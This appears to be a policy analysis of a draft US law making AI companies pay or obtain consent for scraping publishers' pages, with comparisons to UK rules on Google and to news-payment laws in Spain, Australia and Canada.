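The travel site would first have to show that the company's bot took its pages. The site's own logs are good evidence if the bot gives its name, but many scrapers avoid doing so. TollBit's *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content back* (2026) describes scraping services that route requests through people's home internet connections, keep changing their IP addresses and pose as ordinary browsers. The chief executive of Strava, which runs an app for recording exercise, complained that an AI company was scraping the site through an aggregator to hide its identity.

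The draft makes a scraping service's customer liable, but a log doesn't show who the customer is. The other side must hand over relevant documents once a lawsuit is under way, but the publisher needs some evidence against a particular company to get that far.

The publisher must also show that the visit resulted in the training or operation of an AI system, in a summary or other substitute, or in an unauthorised use that broke the site's terms of service. AI use is fairly easy to prove for retrieval if the chatbot cites the article moments after the visit. Training is harder to prove because developers throw away much of what they collect, and the model may have learned the same text from another site that republished it.

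The amount is even harder to work out. Suppose a company makes a $1 billion profit from a model trained on a billion pages, 30,000 of which came from the travel site. An equal split would give the site $30,000, as in the example. But the pages didn't contribute equally, since some contained information the model couldn't have learned elsewhere and others added nothing. The company will also credit much of the profit to its engineers, its computers and its other data. If it is losing money overall, it may argue that it has no profit to surrender.

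Copyright law puts most of this burden on the infringer. According to the legislative notes on Justia, the owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from something other than the copied work. The IAB's draft omits that rule. Under ordinary restitution law, the plaintiff must offer a reasonable estimate, and the wrongdoer bears the risk of any remaining uncertainty. A court could adopt that approach, but publishers would have to argue for it, which the IAB could have avoided by adding a sentence to the draft.

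To recover for lost visits, the travel site would have to show what would have happened if the AI company hadn't used its articles. The chatbot might well have answered from a competitor's site, and the reader still wouldn't have clicked. Agarwal and Sen's experiment doesn't help much here because it removed whole summaries, rather than just one publisher's contribution to them.

Defendants could also cite TollBit figures, reported by Digiday, showing that click-through rates from AI tools fell even for publishers that had given their consent. On websites with AI licensing deals, the rate fell from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth. Many publishers would therefore do better to claim the reasonable value of their content, which depends on prices rather than on what readers would have done.

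### What prices could a court use?

The largest known prices come from licences with big publishers. News Corp signed a five-year deal with OpenAI worth $250 million, according to *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026), which draws on an interview with Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of such deals. News Corp also has a three-year deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026), which gives no figure for Condé Nast. People Inc., which also has a deal with Meta, made $52.7 million from "licensing and other" in the third quarter of 2026, a total that includes money from Apple News.

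It is hard to work out the price of an article from these sums. One executive at People Inc. described its agreement with Meta as "all-you-can-eat", so that deal has no price per article. Kelly says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but training is now the emphasis in only about 40% to 50%. A judge valuing articles used for training might therefore learn more from the older deals.

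The sums also reflect who the publishers are. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, argued in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that News Corp's deal with OpenAI is an exception that other publishers mistake for a baseline. AI companies also negotiated all these prices believing that fair use might let them use the articles for free. If Congress removed that defence, publishers could reasonably argue that their content was worth more. AI companies would answer that part of each payment bought protection from a lawsuit.

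*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide from Prebid, an advertising technology group. At the guide's lowest price, $0.001 a page, the travel site's $60,000 would pay for 60 million fetches. The site makes 2 cents of profit on an average visit, 20 times that price, so it would gain from selling pages only if fewer than one in 20 fetches lost it a visit.

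Scraping services charge much more, up to $22.50 per thousand pages, according to TollBit. That is good evidence that some buyers will pay over 2 cents for a page, but the scraper keeps the money, and part of the price covers getting past the publisher's defences. The price of $0.75 per thousand searches in Rijo (2026), *DeepSeek sets a $0.75 web search price as Cloudflare grades bots*, is even less useful because it is what the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek charges its own customers for web searches, not what it pays publishers.

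The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best-known payment per work, and publishers would want to cite it. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 each. At that rate, an AI company would pay $1.5 million for the travel site's 500 articles, 25 times the price of a licence in the example.

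A court should give that comparison little weight. Anthropic paid to settle claims over pirated copies, after Alsup had ruled that training on the books was lawful. It also faced statutory damages of up to $150,000 per book, which the IAB draft doesn't offer. And a book usually takes far more work than a web article. The best comparison would be a licence between a similar publisher and an AI company for the same use. Most such licences are confidential, but a judge could order the parties to produce theirs.

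### Payment without a lawsuit

AI companies can already pay for pages automatically, although there is little sign that they have paid much. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system lets a website set a flat price for each request. According to Decodo, a company that sells scraping tools, a bot that signals it will pay gets the page, and any other bot gets an error message with the price. Cloudflare verifies the bot's identity and handles the payment. Stack Overflow was an early user, but Decodo describes the system as a private beta.

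Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now also sells a tool that lets websites charge bots for access. Manic (2026) points out in *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* that publishers that charge risk disappearing from AI answers.

TollBit is free to join. In April 2026, nearly 20% of the almost 7,000 publisher sites in its network had earned money from its paywall, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post's Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*. Those sites earned from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands a month.

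TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* counts more than 22 billion AI scrapes in the first half of 2026 and more than 2.6 billion bots sent to the paywall. It doesn't give the number that paid. If every bot sent to the paywall had paid Prebid's lowest price of $0.001, publishers would have made $2.6 million, or about $370 per site over the six months. Sites set their own prices, so those that were paid may have charged much more.

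In March 2026 the IAB Tech Lab (2026) released version 1.0 of its Content Monetization Protocol (CoMP) for a month of public comment. CoMP gives publishers and marketplaces a standard way to tell AI systems what they offer, so that the two sides can agree on terms before any crawling. Its machine-readable tags don't keep bots out. MediaPost's *Tech Lab Proposes Machine-Readable Tag Allowing LLMs To Crawl Content* explains that publishers must set up their own controls for that.

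Anthony Katsur, the Tech Lab's chief executive, would rather charge for each user's question than for each page a bot fetches. "We don't believe cost per crawl scales," he said in 2025, according to AdExchanger's *The IAB Tech Lab Isn't Pulling Any Punches*. His objection is reasonable because an AI company can fetch an article once, store it and use it in thousands of answers. But only the AI company can count those answers, so the Tech Lab also wants companies to log their use of content. *IAB Tech Lab CoMP*, an entry in an online directory of licensing schemes, lists the Tech Lab's CoMP protocol as in progress and not yet widely deployed.

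The group behind RSL, the machine-readable licence, became the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026, with more than 3,000 media brands, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC*. Its first customer is Yahoo, for the AI search engine Scout. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, and the percentage rises as revenue grows, which makes it cheaper for new companies to start. Deck (2026) notes in a Nieman Lab item with the same title that the collective divides the money based on how much content the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher.

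Yahoo's fee is secret, so a court can't yet use it to set a value. On the day of the announcement, the analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, but the estimate comes from an economic model, not from prices anyone has paid. Revenue sharing can also take time to pay publishers. ProRata, a start-up, promises them a share of what its AI answers earn, but Kelly said in September that as far as he knew it hadn't paid them yet.

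Publishers are also trying to agree on what a licence should contain. In October, Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that the newspaper had joined the coalition, which seeks common standards for AI deals.

### How treble damages would change bargaining

An AI company can currently ignore all these systems if it thinks fair use will protect it or nobody will catch it. Under the IAB draft, the chatbot company in the example could buy a licence for $60,000 or take the articles and risk a lawsuit. If losing would cost $110,000, taking the articles is cheaper as long as the company puts its chance of losing below 55% ($60,000 divided by $110,000). Tripling only the loss lowers that threshold to 22%, and tripling the full $110,000 lowers it to 18%. Legal costs and the risk of an injunction would lower it further.

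A company using a disguised bot might well put its chance of losing below 55%, because such bots are hard to trace. If so, ordinary damages wouldn't deter it, but treble damages might. Economists usually justify multiplying damages on the grounds that wrongdoers often escape, and that reasoning supports Hahn's view that tripling is the draft's main deterrent.

However, a company can avoid treble damages without paying anyone. It can identify its bots, keep search separate from scraping and obey robots.txt. It would then stay away from sites that forbid AI bots, and would owe only the basic award to a site that never mentioned them. The threat of treble damages would mainly give AI companies a reason to respect a publisher's refusal. A newspaper with exclusive reporting could then hold out for a good price. The travel site probably couldn't, because the company could get similar information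 about the same beaches from dozens of other sites.

Some lawsuits already end in licences. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Kelly expects The New York Times to do the same before OpenAI sells shares to the public. AI companies also pay when they need something quickly. In August, media executives said that Anthropic thought fair use covered its use of publishers' content and had no plans for licences. By November it had signed one with the Associated Press, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). The deal covered polling data for election night, when Claude's users wanted up-to-the-minute answers.

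Smaller publishers can't threaten a lawsuit so easily, because suing is expensive. The New York Times reported $4 million in AI litigation costs that same month. A site that had lost $5,000 could demand $15,000 under the draft, but an AI company might not reply. A group like the Internet Licensing Collective could be more persuasive, because it could offer one licence covering thousands of sites that might otherwise sue. But its members compete with one another, and the draft doesn't exempt them from antitrust law if they set a price together.

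## Who would the law affect, and what are the objections?

The IAB draft would burden Google most, since it uses one crawler for both search results and AI summaries. Other AI developers would need consent from an enormous number of sites, a requirement that matters less to companies that have already trained their models. Large publishers would gain more than small ones. The exemptions would cover few university projects and no companies whose AI assistants fetch pages for readers.

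### Google's shared crawler

Google's main crawler, Googlebot, copies web pages into Google's search index. Google shows links to pages from the index and, for many searches, also gives some of those pages to a language model, which uses them to write an AI Overview. This second use is called grounding. Because the same crawl supplies both uses, a publisher can't use robots.txt to allow one and block the other. A publisher that blocks Googlebot altogether risks losing the search results that bring in most of its readers.

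Publishers did have some control over how Google's AI used their pages. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, a statement from January 2026, lists Google-Extended, a setting that lets a site stop Google from training its Gemini models on the site's pages, and controls over the previews that appear under links, which also apply to AI Overviews. But Google-Extended didn't keep pages out of AI Overviews, and a link without a preview gives people less reason to click.

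The IAB draft would triple damages for a company that combines a search bot with a scraping bot. "There's obviously one company that does that at a massive scale," an unnamed publishing executive told Digiday. The executive added that with two regulators and the IAB making the same complaint, Google's fair use claims "start to ring hollow". But the regulators are acting on Google's power over search, so their complaints don't show that its fair use claims are weak. Britain's competition regulator says its rule is independent of copyright policy.

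### What Britain required

That regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), decided in October 2025 that Google's position in search was strong enough to justify special rules. It imposed the first of them on 3 June 2026. Under CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must:

- let websites withhold their pages from AI training and grounding, both in search features such as AI Overviews and in other products such as the Gemini assistant
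- not push a site down the ordinary results for using these controls
- tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI features and how often people click on them
- take reasonable steps to credit its sources clearly and accurately.

The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages.

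The rule has large gaps. It covers only AI answers shown to people in Britain, and Google doesn't have to remove anything its models have already learned. Google may also keep using a site's pages if they appear in an open-source dataset. Many publishers objected that this would let Google bypass their refusals, but the CMA replied that such datasets are open to everyone. The rule also doesn't make Google pay for anything. The CMA expects publishers to bargain better once they can refuse, and has promised further work on "a fair exchange of value" if that doesn't happen.

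Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so they could see and block each one. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but would cost more. Google called it an extreme structural remedy. The Guardian's owner and DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, said a second crawler would add little to the load on their servers. The CMA replied that small costs add up over all the sites in Google's index. Googlebot alone made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, so crawling everything twice would be a considerable waste.

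### Google's answer, and the European investigation

On the day of the CMA's decision, Google announced a switch that takes a site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that using the switch won't affect a site's ranking elsewhere in search, but a site that opts out gets no visitors from the AI features. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that the switch was rolling out worldwide by the end of August, so American publishers have it too. PPC Land notes that sites are included by default.

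Google argues that AI features help people find websites, and that controls mustn't make search confusing. It also told the CMA that sites would be "free-riding" if they could refuse training separately from grounding, because they could get visitors from AI products while withholding the material that makes those products possible. Cohen made the same accusation against AI companies. Google's argument has some merit for sites that get many visitors from AI answers, but Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that most sites lose more clicks to the summaries than they gain.

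Publishers may also have more to lose now by opting out of AI Overviews. The feature has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, by Google's count, and some respondents told the CMA that publishers would not dare to leave something so prominent. *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) reports that in July Google began placing Top Stories, its row of news links, inside AI Overviews. A newspaper that opts out could therefore lose one of its best positions in search even if its ranking stays the same.

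The European Commission has been investigating the same conduct since December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commission suspects Google of gaining an unfair advantage by using publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI without paying their owners or letting them opt out. In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they would use Google's switch and what would influence their decision. *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reported that the answers could determine the outcome. Google declined to comment and referred to its June announcement.

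The investigation has since grown. On 29 October, five French publishing groups announced a complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). They called themselves the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to go before the EU's competition authority, but they published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or order it to change its conduct. It has no legal deadline for finishing the investigation (European Interest, *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*).

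The IAB draft would go further than Google's opt-out switch. Suppose the owner of a gardening site has never opened the settings page. In Britain, Google can keep summarising the site's articles. Under the opt-in reading of the draft, Google would be liable, because leaving a default alone is not a "clear, affirmative act" and the site hasn't published any terms for Google to follow. Google would probably have to exclude sites by default and persuade them to opt in, perhaps by paying the ones it needs most.

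Google could argue that it no longer conflates search with scraping, since it respects publishers' separate choices about each. A judge might accept that, but the clause concerns the bot's function, and Googlebot would still collect pages for both. Google could be sure of avoiding triple damages only by running separate crawlers, which the CMA rejected as needlessly expensive. Congress could remove the need for separate crawlers by stating that a working control over each use is enough.

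### Can AI developers get everyone's consent?

Paul Ragusa, an intellectual property lawyer at Baker Botts, expected technology companies to resist the draft because it overrides fair use, a defence they rely on heavily. He also told Digiday that the Trump administration might think the draft restricts training data and so conflicts with its plan to reduce AI regulation. Most of the industry's more detailed arguments are about other proposals, but several apply equally to this one.

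OpenAI told a House of Lords committee, in evidence that became public in January 2024, that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material, because copyright covers nearly everything people write. Getting permission is hard because that material has so many owners. At Prebid's lowest price of $0.001 a page, a billion pages would cost $1 million. If those pages came from 5 million sites, and finding and dealing with each owner cost $50 in staff time, an AI company would spend another $250 million on that work.

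The IAB's best reply is that software can do most of the licensing work. A bot could read a price in a site's licensing file and pay it, and collective licences could cover the sites that join them. But few news sites publish such terms yet, and abandoned blogs never will. Developers would probably leave sites without them out of their training data. The owners of those sites would get nothing, and AI systems would learn less from the sites, even where the owners wouldn't have minded their work being used.

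### Who could afford it?

A law that makes training data expensive tends to favour companies that already have a lot of it. A company founded after the law took effect would have to pay for material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used for free. It would also lack anything like the Facebook posts and YouTube videos that Meta and Google could apparently go on using. One large judgment could bankrupt it.

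However, the law could also help some smaller companies. Google gets publishers' pages for AI because publishers can't realistically leave its search index, and its rivals lack that leverage. The CMA therefore expects its own rule to make competition fairer. But that rule binds only Google, which complained to the CMA about "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group generally sceptical of regulation, also warned of two tiers of obligations. The IAB draft avoids that objection by applying the same test to everyone.

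Licence fees don't have to favour large companies if they rise with revenue, as Yahoo's does. But the draft doesn't require that, and a publisher with exclusive reporting could demand a large fixed sum instead.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google, told the CMA that it had overlooked possible harm to innovation in search. The CMA replied that the changes to Google's models would probably have modest effects, partly because Google has a huge existing index and can pay for content it needs. A new developer has no such index, so this reasoning is weaker for a law that covers all developers.

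### Developers abroad

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers had free access to data and American developers lost fair use. OpenAI was arguing about copyright in general, but the IAB draft would remove fair use as a defense when publishers sue AI companies under it.

The draft covers foreign commerce, so it would treat a Chinese company that scraped American news sites the same as an American one. But a publisher would have trouble collecting from a company with no money or offices in the United States, and it couldn't easily hold the company's American customers liable either. Suppose DeepSeek trained a model on scraped American articles and released it for anyone to download. An American business that ran the model on its own computers would probably owe nothing, because it wouldn't have sent a bot or hired anyone to send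 one. That business could use the articles for less money than a competitor that had licensed them.

That is a weakness in the draft, though OpenAI's conclusion is too strong. American developers could still license material, use works whose copyright has expired and train on text their own models generate. Foreign companies would also gain less of an advantage in retrieval than in training, because a company that sells up-to-date answers to Americans usually has income that a court can reach. Congress could reduce the problem by extending liability to anyone who knowingly uses a model built on unlawfully scraped pages, but far more companies could then be liable.

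### Is training just learning?

AI developers often compare training with reading. A student who learns to write by reading newspapers owes them nothing for essays the student later writes, and Judge Alsup accepted a similar comparison when he ruled for Anthropic. The developers argue that if a model takes only facts and habits of language from an article, it takes nothing the publisher owned.

Publishers can reply that the student helped pay for the newspaper by buying a copy or seeing the advertisements, which the bot didn't do. A model can also use one copy to help answer millions of people, far more than a student could reach by writing essays. These are good reasons for treating the two differently, but the first supports only a very small payment. In the travel site example, an average visit earned 2 cents. If a developer owes what a reader would have brought in, it owes 2 cents for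 the page, however much it earns from the model.

There is little evidence that training reduces publishers' readership, so to justify more, they would have to rely mainly on lost licence fees. The comparison with learning is also barely relevant to retrieval, in which an AI company uses this morning's article much as a rival publisher might.

### Publishers with and without lawyers

In his statement for the IAB, Cohen presented the draft partly as a defence of the "long tail", the many small blogs and sites that depend on advertising. These sites have had little part in licensing so far. Anthony Katsur of the IAB Tech Lab told MediaPost that large publishers had struck some deals while "the mid and long tail remain unheard".

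Under the draft, a publisher that wins in court can recover its legal costs, but an AI company that wins can't. A small site could therefore sue OpenAI without risking having to pay the company's legal costs if it lost. It would still have to pay its own lawyer during the case or find one willing to wait, and judges often cut fee awards when the damages are small. AI companies could fairly object that the one-sided rule also makes weak claims cheaper to bring.

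Evidence would be a bigger problem. To prove that a bot came, a site needs logs of its visits, and many small sites run on rented services that delete logs after a few weeks or never show them to the owner. A developer might train on a page two years after fetching it, when the owner would have no evidence left. People Inc., by contrast, can count the bots it blocks, and that number rose by 600% after it began blocking some bots by default on some of its sites, according to The Current. Congress could help small sites by requiring companies to keep records of what their bots fetch and show them to site owners on request.

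Dependence on Google also affects how a publisher can use a right to refuse. The Current cites a Reuters Institute analysis of 2,756 news sites, on which visits from Google search fell by 33% worldwide in 2025 and by 38% in the United States. Digital Content Next found a loss of only 10% at its median member over eight weeks that summer, but the two figures cover different publishers and periods, and a few very large sites can pull down a total without changing a median. A publisher that has lost a third of its search visits has a stronger reason to sue Google but is less able to risk the visits it still gets.

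The law would reach well beyond news. Yelp, Trainline and Skyscanner all answered the CMA's consultation, and Yelp asked for controls over fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adapts a model to a particular job. AI answers can replace the reviews or travel information that businesses like these provide. A shoe shop, by contrast, may want chatbots to describe its shoes. Under the opt-in reading, it would have to publish its consent before AI companies could safely allow that.

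Publishers could be defendants too, for example if a newspaper had an AI tool fetch and summarise its competitors' stories for its editors.

### A university that releases a model

Suppose a university laboratory scrapes 50,000 news articles, trains a small language model on them and puts it online for anyone to use for free. The draft covers training a system that its provider sells, rents, licenses "or otherwise" uses, so the laboratory would not avoid liability by giving the model away. It would need the exemption for non-commercial academic research.

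The laboratory would probably fail the requirement to anonymise the articles. The exemption also requires that "no monetization occurs", but the draft doesn't specify by whom. If a start-up with no connection to the laboratory downloaded the model and sold a product based on it, the laboratory would lose its exemption on a literal reading. The start-up would probably owe nothing because it never sent a bot.

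The laboratory could forbid commercial use in its licence, but it couldn't be sure everyone would obey. Congress could fix this by counting only money the researchers or their university make. It would also have to drop the anonymity condition for the exemption to be of much use. And it would have to decide whether to include nonprofit laboratories outside universities.

State universities might avoid most of this liability. The Constitution generally protects states from being sued for money in federal court, and in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) the Supreme Court held that Congress had failed to remove that protection in copyright cases. The draft counts government bodies as persons who can be liable, but it relies on Congress's power to regulate commerce, which Congress can't use to take away states' immunity. As a private university, Stanford could therefore owe damages for a project that the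 University of California could carry out without paying.

Many researchers don't need an exemption. The draft wouldn't cover a historian who scrapes old newspapers to count how often they mention inflation, because the project doesn't train a generative AI system or use one to produce anything. But if the historian uses a language model to sort the articles by topic, the labels are probably an "output", which would bring the project under the draft.

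### Web archives

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, uses crawlers to preserve web pages. These crawlers count as bots under the draft, but the Archive would not be liable merely for saving a page, because the draft imposes liability only when the purpose is to exploit content with generative AI. The Archive would need consent if it added a chatbot that answered questions from its collection.

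The law is harder to apply to an archive that knows AI companies train on its copies. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes enormous collections of web pages, has supplied many of these companies. A publisher could argue that a visit from Common Crawl's crawler "results in" the training of a model, as the draft requires. Common Crawl could answer that it sends the crawler to make a public collection, not to train a model. It would probably win if a court enforced the draft's purpose requirement.

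The AI company that downloaded the collection might also avoid liability, since it didn't cause the bot's visit. If publishers can't sue either one, they can protect themselves only by keeping archives out. The Current reports that The New York Times and The Guardian have already begun to restrict the Internet Archive because of AI. The draft gives them no reason to stop. It might also encourage other publishers to do the same, since bots that openly collect pages for AI would become riskier to run, while archives would remain a safe source for AI companies. Making AI companies liable for what they do with archived pages would protect publishers better without affecting libraries.

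### Assistants that fetch pages for readers

Suppose a blind reader asks an AI assistant to open a newspaper article and summarise it. The draft law exempts the reader as an individual user, but the company that runs the assistant would need the newspaper's consent, because it used a bot to fetch the page and generative AI to summarise it. The draft has no exception for accessibility, translation or other help that a reader requests.

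A newspaper has a reasonable complaint if an AI summary replaces a reader's visit. But some assistants are built into the browser and summarise a page the reader has already opened, so the newspaper has had its visit and could show its advertisements. The AI company could still be liable, because the draft's definition of a bot is broad enough to include browsers. It would owe very little for one article, but a court could order it to switch the feature off for that newspaper's whole site.

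The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would treat assistants differently. It also defines bots broadly and includes AI agents by name. It would require bots to identify themselves and state their purpose, but it wouldn't make every fetch without consent unlawful. Toshit Panigrahi, the chief executive of TollBit, told The Current that requiring bots to identify themselves would be "the smallest piece of legislation that everyone can get behind".

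AI companies may object that even requiring bots to identify themselves is a burden. TollBit replies that a bot can do this more easily and cheaply than it can hide, and that Googlebot already does. That is true of the technical work, but a site could then block a reader's assistant while admitting people who use an ordinary browser. Neither bill distinguishes between a company that fetches millions of articles and software that reads one article aloud to someone who can't see it, though a publisher may have good reasons to refuse the first and has much weaker reasons to refuse the second.

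## Have laws that make technology companies pay publishers worked elsewhere?

Laws in Australia and Canada have brought publishers hundreds of millions of dollars, but companies that could manage without news have dropped it to avoid paying. Google closed Google News in Spain in 2014, and Meta has blocked news in Canada since 2023. Australia responded to this tactic in August 2026 with a levy that platforms owe whether or not they carry news. Lawmakers wrote all these laws for services that show links, headlines and extracts. India has proposed making AI companies pay for the work they train on, but hasn't enacted the proposal.

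### Spain's compulsory fee

In 2014 Spain changed its copyright law to make news aggregators, which list headlines and short extracts from many sites, pay publishers "equitable compensation". A copyright society called CEDRO would collect the money. Publishers couldn't waive the fee, so a site couldn't let Google list its stories for free even if it wanted to.

Google News carried no advertising, and Google closed the Spanish edition in December 2014, about two weeks before Spain's law requiring a fee to publishers took effect, so it owed nothing for that edition. The association of large newspapers that had lobbied for the fee asked the government to prevent the closure.

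The economists Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal compared Google News users with similar people who hadn't used it. After Google News closed in Spain, its users read about 20% less news overall and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers accounted for most of that loss, and large ones saw no significant change. Using data on outlets, Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil estimated that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14%. A report by the consultancy NERA found a drop of 6% overall and 14% for small publishers. A publishers' association that opposed the law paid for that report, but the independent studies also found declines.

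In November 2021 Spain adopted European Union rules that let each publisher negotiate its own terms, and Google News returned in June 2022. A 2013 German law had already shown the limits of that approach. It let publishers charge for extracts or waive the charge, and Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that wouldn't waive it. Axel Springer, one of Europe's largest publishers, refused to waive the charge for about two weeks in 2014. It reported that visits from Google's search results fell by 40% and visits from Google News by 80%, and then let Google use its extracts for free.

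### Australia's threat of arbitration

Australia's parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021. Australian Treasury's *Parliament passes News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021) describes the code's purpose as correcting the imbalance in bargaining power between publishers and platforms. The code set no price, but it allowed the Treasurer to "designate" a platform, which would then have to negotiate with eligible news businesses. If the two sides couldn't agree on payment, each would make a final offer. Arbitrators would normally have to choose one of the two, so an extreme offer was likely to lose.

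Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook, now Meta, blocked news there for about a week shortly before the final vote. The government then amended the bill so that the Treasurer had to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. The threat of designation was enough to make Google and Meta sign more than 30 deals between them, and no Treasurer designated either company.

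The terms were confidential, but Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator when it designed the code, put the total at more than A$200 million a year. News Corp, Nine and other large companies got deals early. The public broadcaster ABC used its money to hire more than 50 regional journalists. Google also paid SBS, another public broadcaster, and The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, but Meta refused to make deals with either. They couldn't take Meta to arbitration because the Treasurer hadn't designated the company under the code.

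In March 2024 Meta announced that it wouldn't renew its deals with Australian publishers, reportedly worth about A$70 million a year. The Treasurer could still have designated Meta under the code, but Meta could have avoided it by blocking news again, as it had already done in Canada. Nine cut about 200 jobs that June, citing the loss of Meta's money and weak advertising.

### The levy that replaced the threat

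Australia's Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive on 20 August 2026. It charges large search and social media companies 2.5% of their Australian digital advertising revenue, even if they carry no news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). The threshold is A$250 million of such revenue a year (Australian Taxation Office, *News bargaining incentive*). Meta, Google and TikTok should all exceed it. LinkedIn may too, although a minister said shortly before the vote that this wasn't yet certain.

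A platform can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight publishers. Every dollar it pays a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and every dollar it pays a smaller one cancels A$2. A platform with A$2 billion in advertising revenue would owe A$50 million, which it could cancel with about A$33 million in deals with large publishers or A$25 million with smaller ones. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the charge. The government had planned to lower that limit to 17% but backed down after Nine and News Corp objected, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026).

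At a press conference, the Australian Government estimated that publishers would get A$200 million to A$250 million a year if the platforms made deals, and A$350 million to A$400 million if they paid the charge. The lower range is about what Sims thought the old code produced, so deals under the new law may do little more than restore the earlier payments.

If platforms pay the charge, the money goes into a fund for news businesses. UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, explains how the government will divide the fund. A tenth goes in equal parts to the news agency Australian Associated Press and to grants for very small publishers. Other outlets share the rest according to how many editorial staff they employ, not counting presenters and opinion writers. Outlets that are smaller, regional or serve diverse communities get extra weight. A publisher can take money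 from the fund even if it has deals with platforms.

It is too early to tell whether the levy works. According to the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*, a deal counts only if the platform finalises it before its reporting period ends. The tax office applies the law from the 2025–26 financial year, while UTS gives 1 January 2025 as the start, presumably because some companies' accounts follow the calendar year. A company that made no deals in 2025 may therefore already owe the full charge for that year. UTS points out that platforms can still choose which publishers to make deals with.

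The American government has objected to the law. In June, Meta argued that the levy breached Australia's free trade agreement with the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). The Australian government disagrees. After the law passed, some Republicans called for retaliation against Australia (Gao, 2026, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*).

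Australia deliberately left AI out of its levy. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, said the levy deals with news "in its existing form" and that a separate copyright review would consider AI.

### Canada gets Google's money and loses Facebook's readers

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, copied much of the Australian code but left less to a minister's discretion. A platform that met the act's tests had to bargain with news outlets, with final-offer arbitration if talks failed, unless it won an exemption by paying enough of them. The act covered only platforms that made news available, and Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023, before the duty to bargain took effect. Meta has paid nothing under the act.

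Google threatened to remove news links too, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The government had estimated that its draft rules would cost Google C$172 million. In return, Google got a five-year exemption and could deal with one organisation, the Canadian Journalism Collective, instead of hundreds of publishers. Broadcasters get at most 37% of the money, including 7% for the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, and newspapers and online outlets get the rest. The collective divides the money according to how much journalistic work each outlet pays for.

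The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, studied the first year of Meta's ban. Canadian outlets lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram, and 43% across all social media. About 30% of the local outlets that had used social media stopped posting there. People still shared news on Facebook as screenshots, which don't link to the publisher's site.

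These figures measure engagement, not visits or income, so they don't show how much money the outlets lost. They do suggest that the act helped some publishers and hurt others. A newspaper with many journalists gets a large share of Google's money and has readers who visit its site directly. A small-town site that found most of its readers on Facebook gets a small share and may have lost more than it receives.

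Meta was still blocking news links in November 2026, according to *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026). Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, hoped to restore news by the end of the year and thought trade talks with the United States would "very likely" settle the matter. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) doubts that Meta would restore news if it had to pay, so he expects Canada to weaken or repeal the act. He notes that Canada had already given up its digital services tax in 2025.

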